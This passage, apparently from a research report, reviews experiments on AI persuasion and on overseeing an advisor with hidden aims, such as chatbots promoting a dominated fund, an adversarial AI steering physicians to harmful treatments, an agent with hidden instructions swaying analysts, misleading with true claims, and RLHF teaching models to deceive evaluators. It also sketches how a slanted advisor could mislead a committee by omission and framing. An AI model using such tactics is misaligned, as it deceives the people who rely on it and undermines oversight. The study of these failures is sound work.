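(payment − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee)

| Payment per period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 | A |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 | B |

The two funds are equal at a payment of about 66.7 units. Below that, A pays more however the index moves, and above it, B pays more. Economists call the worse fund "dominated" because no attitude to risk could justify choosing it. The experiment therefore has an objectively wrong answer, which most tests of persuasion lack.

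Investors fixed their payment before seeing the exact fees. Some then chose a fund alone, and others first chatted with an AI advisor running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Greubel and colleagues instructed the advisor to promote a randomly chosen fund but suggested no arguments or tactics. When they asked the same model neutrally for the better fund, it answered correctly 99% of the time, so an advisor promoting the dominated fund was not just confused about the fees.

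Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A neutrally presented chatbot raised this by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the dominated one. Other investors got advice from a chatbot presented as their bank's, from a fellow participant, or from someone who reported working as a financial advisor. The human advisors earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted.

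| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the dominated one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Most of this took very little conversation, as investors most often sent one message and few sent more than three. Both fees were also available to them throughout, so the advisor did not need to hide anything.

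Being able to choose well without advice gave investors only partial protection against bad advice. Among those who paid in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund on their own, but only about 48% did so after either chatbot promoted the worse one. Lay advisors reduced the figure only to 70.5%. These investors had higher financial literacy on average, but Greubel and colleagues point out that many may have just picked the lower percentage fee, which is the right choice for large payments. Investors who chose that way would have had no calculation of their own to check a fluent argument against.

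The larger effect of the chatbots is harder to explain. Human and AI advisors made broadly similar arguments, mostly about fees, and exchanged similar numbers of messages. In blind ratings of the transcripts for persuasiveness by GPT-5 mini, the AI's advice averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human advice 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings cut the gap in success between AI and human advisors from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another developer, gave similar ratings, which is some evidence against GPT-5 mini having favoured prose like its own. Investors also knew whether their advisor was an AI, and some may have trusted it more for that reason.

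Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The fund experiment tests this only in part, because investors who took the dominated fund didn't know they were acting against their interest and lost very little money. The index rose by 18% per period on average, so the six payments together grew to about 11.1 times one payment. For someone paying in 100 units, the wrong fund cost an average of 2 × 11.1, or about 22 units, which was less than 6 pence at 400 units to £1. The result is therefore weak evidence about choices with a house or a job at stake.

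The comparison with trained people is also inconclusive. The chatbots led slightly more investors to the dominated fund than the financial advisors did, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Only about a hundred investors heard a financial advisor promote the dominated fund, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of several percentage points in either direction. Greubel and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the laboratory, a study in which Indian life insurance agents working for commission recommended strictly dominated products.

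For a ministry, the investors' choices are a better guide than the prediction, since committee members have even less of their own money at stake. Suppose five members choose between two projects, each consults the same advisor privately, and they vote without discussion. If each member is right 64% of the time without advice, a majority will be right about 74% of the time. If slanted advice cuts each member's chance of being right to 34%, the majority's chance falls to about 23%. Voting usually corrects mistakes because people make different ones, but it magnifies a slant that every member hears. Discussion could prevent this, provided at least one member has worked through the figures and can explain them to the rest.

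### Disclosing the conflict of interest

Greubel and colleagues used the bank's chatbot to test the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Investors who used it knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on what the investor chose. The researchers expected this to make investors sceptical, but their choices did not differ significantly from those of investors who used the neutral chatbot.

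The notice left out the size of the bonus and which fund earned it. An attentive investor could have guessed which fund, since a bank will normally have its chatbot recommend the one that earns the bonus. In a cheap-talk model, such a recommendation carries no information, because the bank would make it whether or not the fund was better. Investors should therefore have relied on their own judgement and chosen the better fund about 64% of the time. But the chatbot also gave reasons, which investors could check against the fees. Those who followed its advice may have done so because they found the reasons convincing, not because they trusted the bank.

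More specific labels may not work much better. Greubel and colleagues report that Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that persuasive chatbots led people to select sponsored products more often, and that explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce this effect. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments without an advisor, involving more than 2,500 people, in which slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' views on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, even when researchers warned them about the bias beforehand.

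A misaligned advisor poses a harder problem than a bank does, because a developer can't disclose an aim it hasn't discovered. The bank knows which fund earns the bonus, and a regulator can require it to say so. The developer could honestly tell the ministry only that the model might have aims of its own, which is an even vaguer warning than the one the investors received.

Greubel and colleagues therefore suggest checking the advice itself. Under their rule, a firm's chatbot could not recommend a product if an equivalent one paid at least as much in every circumstance, unless the firm documented a reason specific to that customer. The rule works for index funds because anyone can rank them by arithmetic. No similar rule could rank a flood barrier against a rail link, though one could still catch a plainly inferior bid for the same barrier.

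They also suggest monitoring customer satisfaction. On a five-point scale, investors gave the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the dominated one. Over thousands of conversations, a drop of that size could prompt an audit. Monitoring satisfaction would not help an individual customer, who has no other conversation to compare with their own.

### Physicians advised by an adversarial AI

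Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited experts in the decisions being studied, which investors and online shoppers rarely are. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injury and disease. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases in that field.

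Every physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The model had instructions to steer them towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
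| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

Of the experiments with a hidden objective, this one casts the most doubt on the idea that a qualified person will catch bad advice. The physicians had training, and a consensus of their colleagues rejected each harmful option.

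Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the result. The experiment compared a helpful AI with a harmful one, so the gap of 47 percentage points in harmful decisions does not measure the damage relative to physicians working alone, who might have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time. The physicians also worked from case records rather than treating patients. In a hospital, a nurse or pharmacist might question a treatment, and the patient's condition might show that the diagnosis was wrong before much harm was done. The experiment left out these checks to measure the AI's influence on its own.

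### Analysts and an honest advocate

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) comes closest of these experiments to testing the effect of emphasis, because the AI argued only for defensible options and was instructed to be honest. By contrast, when an advisor recommends a harmful treatment, a colleague could recognise the advice as wrong.

The researchers, working with Anthropic, asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to evaluate an advisory programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. Each spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then recommended either expanding the programme or ending it. Along the way they had to make four judgement calls, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

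- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
- whether to adjust for differences between farms or compare how their results changed over time
- whether to cover all the cooperative's members or only the enrolled farms
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production

For each of these calls and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden prompt instructions to argue for its assigned side without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

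The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time across the four judgement calls, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When analysts had already taken a side, an agent that favoured the other side made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch.

The agent had less success when it argued directly for expanding or ending the programme. Recommendations differed by roughly 20 percentage points depending on the coin flip for that decision, which is not enough to rule out chance with 50 participants. But the four earlier coin flips by themselves predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This second analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

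If this result holds up, an advisor could do more by influencing how people measure a programme than by arguing for a conclusion. The coin flips here were independent and often pushed the analysis in different directions. An advisor with an aim would choose all four results to suit it, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model chooses which tests to order. It could then leave the recommendation to the analyst. In the funding case, the advisor might suggest comparing projects by jobs created per pound, over a period that starts when each project opens. Both suggestions sound reasonable, but the second leaves a six-year wait for a grid connection out of the comparison.

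The analysts' accounts would not have revealed the agent's influence. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not forgotten what happened. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. An inquiry into the data centre vote would face the same problem, because committee members would sincerely give the briefing's reasons as their own.

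The 86% figure probably overstates how readily experts would follow an agent into a mistake. Both options were always defensible, so the analysts lost nothing by agreeing and avoided an argument. The agent was also instructed to give way when the data were clearly against it. Deferring might be sensible for someone with an hour to finish a task about a fictional cooperative. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens a safeguard against choosing the analysis to fit the results.

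Even so, the experiment shows a problem that fact-checking can't address. The experts formally made every decision, but coin flips settled most of them. This is at odds with the usual assumption about such work, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes as the agent writing the code while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

### Omission

None of these experiments isolates the effect of omission. The advisors in the shopping, fund and medical experiments could combine false statements, emphasis and omission, so the effect of omission alone is unknown. The investors could see both fees and the analysts had the full data, which limited how much an advisor could achieve just by leaving things out. A committee member who has only the briefing is in a weaker position than either group.

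Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving people two briefings that were identical except that one left out a decisive fact, such as the grid operator's letter. They could then count how many people chose differently and how many asked about the missing subject. Adding a third briefing that misstated the fact would show whether omission steers people as effectively as lying, and whether they notice it less.

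*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about advisors that openly withhold advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other knew that its AI would advise on only some of them. The researchers chose the silent cases at random and kept the quality of the advice the same for both groups. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

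People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it was sometimes silent, while those who didn't tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation is that confident users find it tiring to keep weighing the AI's view against their own, so silence spares them some mental effort, while less confident users lose help they wanted.

The users here knew when they were getting no advice, and the advisor had no aim, unlike in the case of a briefing that omits a letter. But the result suggests that an advisor with an aim might become more persuasive on the few decisions that mattered to it by declining to comment on most others, at least with people who think of themselves as experts. It would only have to keep quiet, while the disloyal advisor in Sobel's model of credibility has to earn trust by giving good advice.

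### Advice from an AI with no assigned aim

The effects look very different when nobody tells the AI what to promote. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made donation decisions with real incentives after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Donations did not differ between the three groups, although the AI shared more facts and stated its opinion more often than the human advisors did. Participants also judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, as well as more sycophantic.

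This is good evidence that advice can sound convincing without changing behaviour. A ministry that asked its committee members to rate the advisor would learn little about how much the advisor had swayed them. It is weaker evidence that AI advice has no effect, because an advisor without a fixed aim could encourage some people to give more and others to give less, changing individual donations a great deal without changing the average. An advisor with a hidden objective pushes everyone in the same direction, so its effect shows up in the average. People may also hold firmer views about charity than about fund fees, and so need an advisor less.

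In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment with 1,500 participants, an ordinary AI favoured people's initial inclinations but on average drew their choices closer together. The pattern held for moral and non-moral questions and for simple and complex ones. In an accompanying survey, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the vast majority of expert predictions were in the opposite direction.

The AI in that experiment offered disproportionately many considerations on the user's side. But it also offered considerations on the other side, and these evidently carried more weight with people who had not thought of them. An advisor with a hidden objective would have a reason to leave those out. The reassuring result therefore depends on the advisor being only mildly incomplete. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more sycophantic, the effect weakened, which shows that the slant mattered.

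They also looked for signs that the market would make matters worse, and found few. Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic AI, and leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time. People who used AI more often outside the experiment moved further from their initial leanings than other participants did. This helps them when the advisor is informative, but it would harm them more than others if the advisor were like the one that promoted the dominated fund.

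## Persuasion contests and tests of defences

The fund experiment involved too few financial advisors to show whether the chatbots persuaded better than trained people. Larger contests have settled this for open argument, in which the persuader makes the case for one side. Researchers have also tested ways to weaken an AI's influence, including shortening its messages, forbidding false claims, and warning people before the conversation.

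### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest between AI and skilled human persuaders. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, listeners rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

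The AI competed against ordinary online workers, the top performers in a four-round tournament of 1,154 people, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, received about eight hours' pay for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

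| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI therefore moved listeners by about 13 points on a scale of agreement, whereas the fund experiment measured the share of people who chose differently. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of these estimates reached the AI's average.

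These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people already persuade about as well as anyone could. They do not refute the prediction itself, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey.

In the last experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI was clearly better at raising money, but people often give to charity willingly, and £1 is a small sum.

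### Length and speed

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap by coaching the debaters. They invited them back for two four-hour sessions, and 43 came. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

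Restricting the AI worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

The restriction removed most of the AI's text. Multiplying the average message length by the average number of turns gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI, 350 for the restricted one and 280 for the coached debaters. The AI's factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners changed their views.

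The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation, yet they matched a restricted AI that made 12. Human debaters may persuade more with each claim. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it does not show which mattered more. Only length could matter in a written briefing, which arrives all at once.

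A ministry could easily impose a word limit. This would restrict the AI much less than a low-bandwidth oracle's short list of answers, since the AI would still write its own sentences. The restricted AI no longer outperformed the debaters, but it still moved listeners by nearly ten points. A limit could also make omission harder to detect, even as it makes it harder to persuade by sheer volume, because an advisor with 300 words for each project has a good excuse for leaving out the grid operator's letter.

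### Facts, tailoring and accuracy

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025), helps explain why volume matters. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The models moved listeners by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Storytelling helped less, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

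Tailoring arguments to the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the listener's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on conversations labelled with people's age, gender, politics and other details. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average across the methods, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found something similar in a setting closer to advice. In an experiment with 407 people who knew nothing about the subject, an AI argued against experts' recommendations, and the most persuasive version was neutral in tone and not tailored to the user.

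People's own explanations are consistent with this. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants whose belief in a conspiracy theory had fallen after a conversation with an AI mostly credited its facts, evidence and logic. Far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise.

Keeping committee members' personal details from the advisor would therefore protect them less than it might seem. These experiments suggest that the advisor most needs facts that support its case, and the application may contain 30 true statements in favour of the data centre.

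Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, because telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

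Listeners were poor at noticing false information. In the later contest with debaters, how much of a persuader's information was false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had made things up. Fact-checking by someone else would therefore catch errors that listeners miss.

The 2025 study also shows how a system can become more persuasive without instructions about technique. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of two freely available models by 2.3 points on average and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger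 model. This method doesn't require the system to have an aim of its own, because it selects text for its effect on readers, as training on users' ratings can also do.

### From opinions to actions

Most of these results concern what people said they believed. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured the actions of 14,779 British adults. An AI talked to each of them about a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or child poverty. Participants could then sign it with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

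Effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instruction, those that raised support for a petition more did not produce more signatures (a correlation of 0.05). The second compared eight persuasion strategies and again found no reliable relationship (0.18). Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for producing signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the techniques raised signatures by 23.7 points.

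The AI changed both opinions and actions, but researchers cannot rank methods by their effect on opinions and expect the same ranking for behaviour. The conclusion about ranking needs some caution, because all eight strategies worked fairly well on signing, and a moderate relationship would be hard to detect with so few strategies and such small differences between them.

The researchers also found that the two effects came from different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

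A committee vote has real consequences, like a signature, but members have to vote anyway. An advisor therefore doesn't need to persuade them to act, only to change which project they think is best. The results on opinions are probably the better guide here, although no experiment in this group tested a vote that members had to cast.

### Restricting an AI to accurate claims

A rule against false claims may not stop an AI from misleading people if false claims are not what makes it persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false.

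| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

Without the rule, the AI was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. The standard safeguards made little difference, because the model almost always followed its instructions. Participants also rated the AI as more informative and its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theories than when it argued against them.

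Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by roughly two thirds and left the helpful effect almost unchanged. The share of its supporting claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%. Part of the improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

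In the remaining conversations the AI followed the rule but still promoted the theory, and its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. The AI stressed suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false. This experiment comes closer than any other persuasion experiment to measuring selective advice.

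The rule would probably protect the ministry less. Few true statements support a false conspiracy theory, but an AI could argue for the data centre accurately by citing jobs, tax revenue and local investment, even though the case for it is weak on balance. The rule is also only an instruction. The model in this experiment had no reason to disobey it, but a misaligned advisor might, so the ministry would need to check the accuracy of its advice independently.

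The models also behaved very differently when the researchers allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. About 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude was at least as persuasive.

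Corrections worked well. After the conversation, participants learned that the AI might have misled them, and then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started.

Unlike an overseer, the second AI had the first AI's instructions, so it knew which way the advice leaned. It could also rebut each false claim in the transcript, whereas a briefing that omits the grid operator's letter contains no false sentence about the grid. The participants received their correction within minutes, but a ministry might not discover the missing letter until construction had begun.

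### Warnings and short lessons

Another defence is to prepare the listener rather than restrict the AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a lesson only a few sentences long. The lesson explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. Participants then talked to an AI that tried to change their views.

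The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. On average, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The pooled reduction was about two points on the 100-point scale, because the AI had not moved people far on some topics. The second experiment also told some participants which side the AI would take, but this worked no better than the general warning.

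This is a large proportional effect for a few sentences, and more encouraging than the fund experiment, where disclosing a conflict of interest made no significant difference. The subject may explain the contrast, since people usually have political opinions to fall back on when they distrust an argument, whereas many of the investors had no calculation of their own. If so, a warning would help a committee member who already knew something about grid capacity more than one who had only the briefing.

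A longer lesson had a less certain effect. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model and choose outputs at each stage of its training. Afterwards, an AI asked them for a charitable donation, asked them for money without stating a cause, or recommended a hotel. Among 274 participants, those who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who had watched a video about the history of AI. If half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would be. The confidence interval only just excluded no effect.

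Neither experiment showed that people became better at telling good advice from bad. Fan and colleagues' tutorial reduced persuasion in both the charity conversations and the dubious ones, though the differences within each kind of conversation were small. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, but they did not test whether it also made people ignore sound arguments.

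The fund experiment shows why this matters. Suppose a warning had halved both the 23.6 percentage points that good advice added to the share of correct choices and the 29.3 points that bad advice took away. It would then cost 11.8 points whenever the advice was good and save about 14.7 whenever it was bad. It would improve choices overall only if the advice was bad more than 45% of the time:

11.8 ÷ (11.8 + 14.7) = 0.45

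A ministry that thought so poorly of its advisor should stop using it. If an advisor is usually right, a useful warning would have to make people check its advice more carefully rather than believe it less.

### What carries over to a committee

Most participants in these contests were lay people with little at stake who heard one side of an argument in a single short conversation. A committee of experts has more time and knowledge, and can consult other sources. These differences should help the committee resist persuasion, but the evidence suggests that some help less than others.

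Knowledge offers only modest protection. In the contest with debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people with more investment expertise felt less influenced by an AI's advice, but the difference in how far they moved towards it was smaller and not statistically significant in a direct comparison. The physicians who made harmful decisions on an adversarial AI's advice knew far more about their subject than participants in either study did about theirs.

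Having money at stake does not make people immune to persuasion either. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid participants for correct answers in a quiz. Those who worked alone got 70% right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answers, and to 62% when humans who were paid to persuade argued for them. The payments to participants were still small compared with a career or a public budget.

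Waiting before a decision may help more. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the listeners from their contest five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If a ministry waited a month between briefing and vote, more than half of the effect of any slant might therefore fade, provided that members did not reread the briefing. An advisor can also return to the subject repeatedly. These contests did not test that, although field experiments have examined covert persuasion over several weeks.

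In the 2025 study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, though they also contained much more text. Committee members who only read a briefing may therefore be easier to protect than members who question the advisor at length.

The AI in these contests argued openly for one side, so listeners could see that it was trying to persuade them. An advisor that seems neutral gives its audience less reason to resist, which probably makes the committee more vulnerable in this respect. Orchinik and Rand's result suggests that awareness of persuasion helps people resist it, since telling them that an AI might be trying to persuade them weakened its effect.

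Experience with an advisor can create the same awareness, but in one study it did so only when people learned whether the advice had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI. For some participants the AI was right in each of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong every time. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, those with the reliable AI then accepted its advice 67% of the time, and those with the unreliable AI 21% of the time. Among participants who did not learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. Even participants who had received the answers could not tell why the advisor was repeatedly wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

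Big public projects provide almost none of this feedback. Liu and colleagues found a partial substitute. When quiz takers stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they became less willing to follow Claude's advice, and their agreement with it dropped from 73% to 61%. A committee could create such moments by asking its advisor questions that members can already answer. This would expose an advisor that is careless or slanted in general, but some of the questions would have to be about data centres to expose an aim confined to them.

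## Experiments on judging an advisor that knows more than the judge

Overseers can catch a careless advisor by asking questions they already know the answers to, but they mostly need advice on questions they can't answer. Researchers recreate this situation by giving the advisor a text that a judge, standing in for the overseers, can't see, or by choosing subjects the advisor knows better than the judge. The judge then chooses between a right and a wrong answer. The researchers know which answer is right, so they can count how often the advisor misleads the judge.

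### A consultant who may be lying

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test of a single advisor, called "consultancy". A consultant reads a short science fiction story and argues for one of two answers to a question about it. The researchers assign the wrong answer half the time. The judge hasn't read the story but can question the consultant and see short quotations that the software has checked are genuine.

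This setup is the closest laboratory model of a possibly misaligned advisor. The consultant has all the evidence and argues for its answer whether or not it is right, so the judge must decide from the conversation whether to believe it. The experiment is a deliberately bad case because the consultant is wrong half the time. A ministry's advisor would presumably be wrong far less often, but the ministry would also be less suspicious of it than these judges were of their consultants.

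In the first experiments, most consultants came from a university debating team. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, but dishonest consultants deceived them in 40% of cases. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its clumsy lies were easy to spot.

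A later model did much better at this on a different subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. The consultant was GPT-4o, which argued that a claim was true or false and cited sources. Pooling their 448 consultancy sessions gives these results:

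| Consultant's answer | Judges right beforehand | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 61% | 37% |

Overall accuracy went from 61% to 60% because the two effects cancelled out. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the consultant changed the judge's mind about half the time. Judges were also overconfident. Their average squared error (the Brier score) was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "50%".

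The most common reason for these failures resembles the case of the missing letter. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the story experiment with GPT-4 Turbo as the consultant and examined every wrong judgement. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence. The consultant often quoted genuine passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when the consultant gave none, they couldn't tell whether it was hiding the evidence or none existed. Michael and colleagues, who used human consultants, had found the same problem in 52% of their failed consultancies.

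These consultants could also make unsupported claims, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of omission. They do show that questioning the advisor is a weak remedy for omission. A committee member who asks, "Is there anything against the data centre?" still depends on the advisor for the answer.

Khan and colleagues made consultants more skilful by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. This helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, and AI judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for the truth, so they have more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods.

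A real advisor also picks its own answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using only the cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so their approval revealed almost nothing about which answers were wrong.

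### Evaluators misled after training on approval

Developers train the advisors they sell on human approval rather than assigning them wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affected people's ability to spot errors. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

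| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, from general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from an automatic stand-in for approval | 29.6% | 47.9% |

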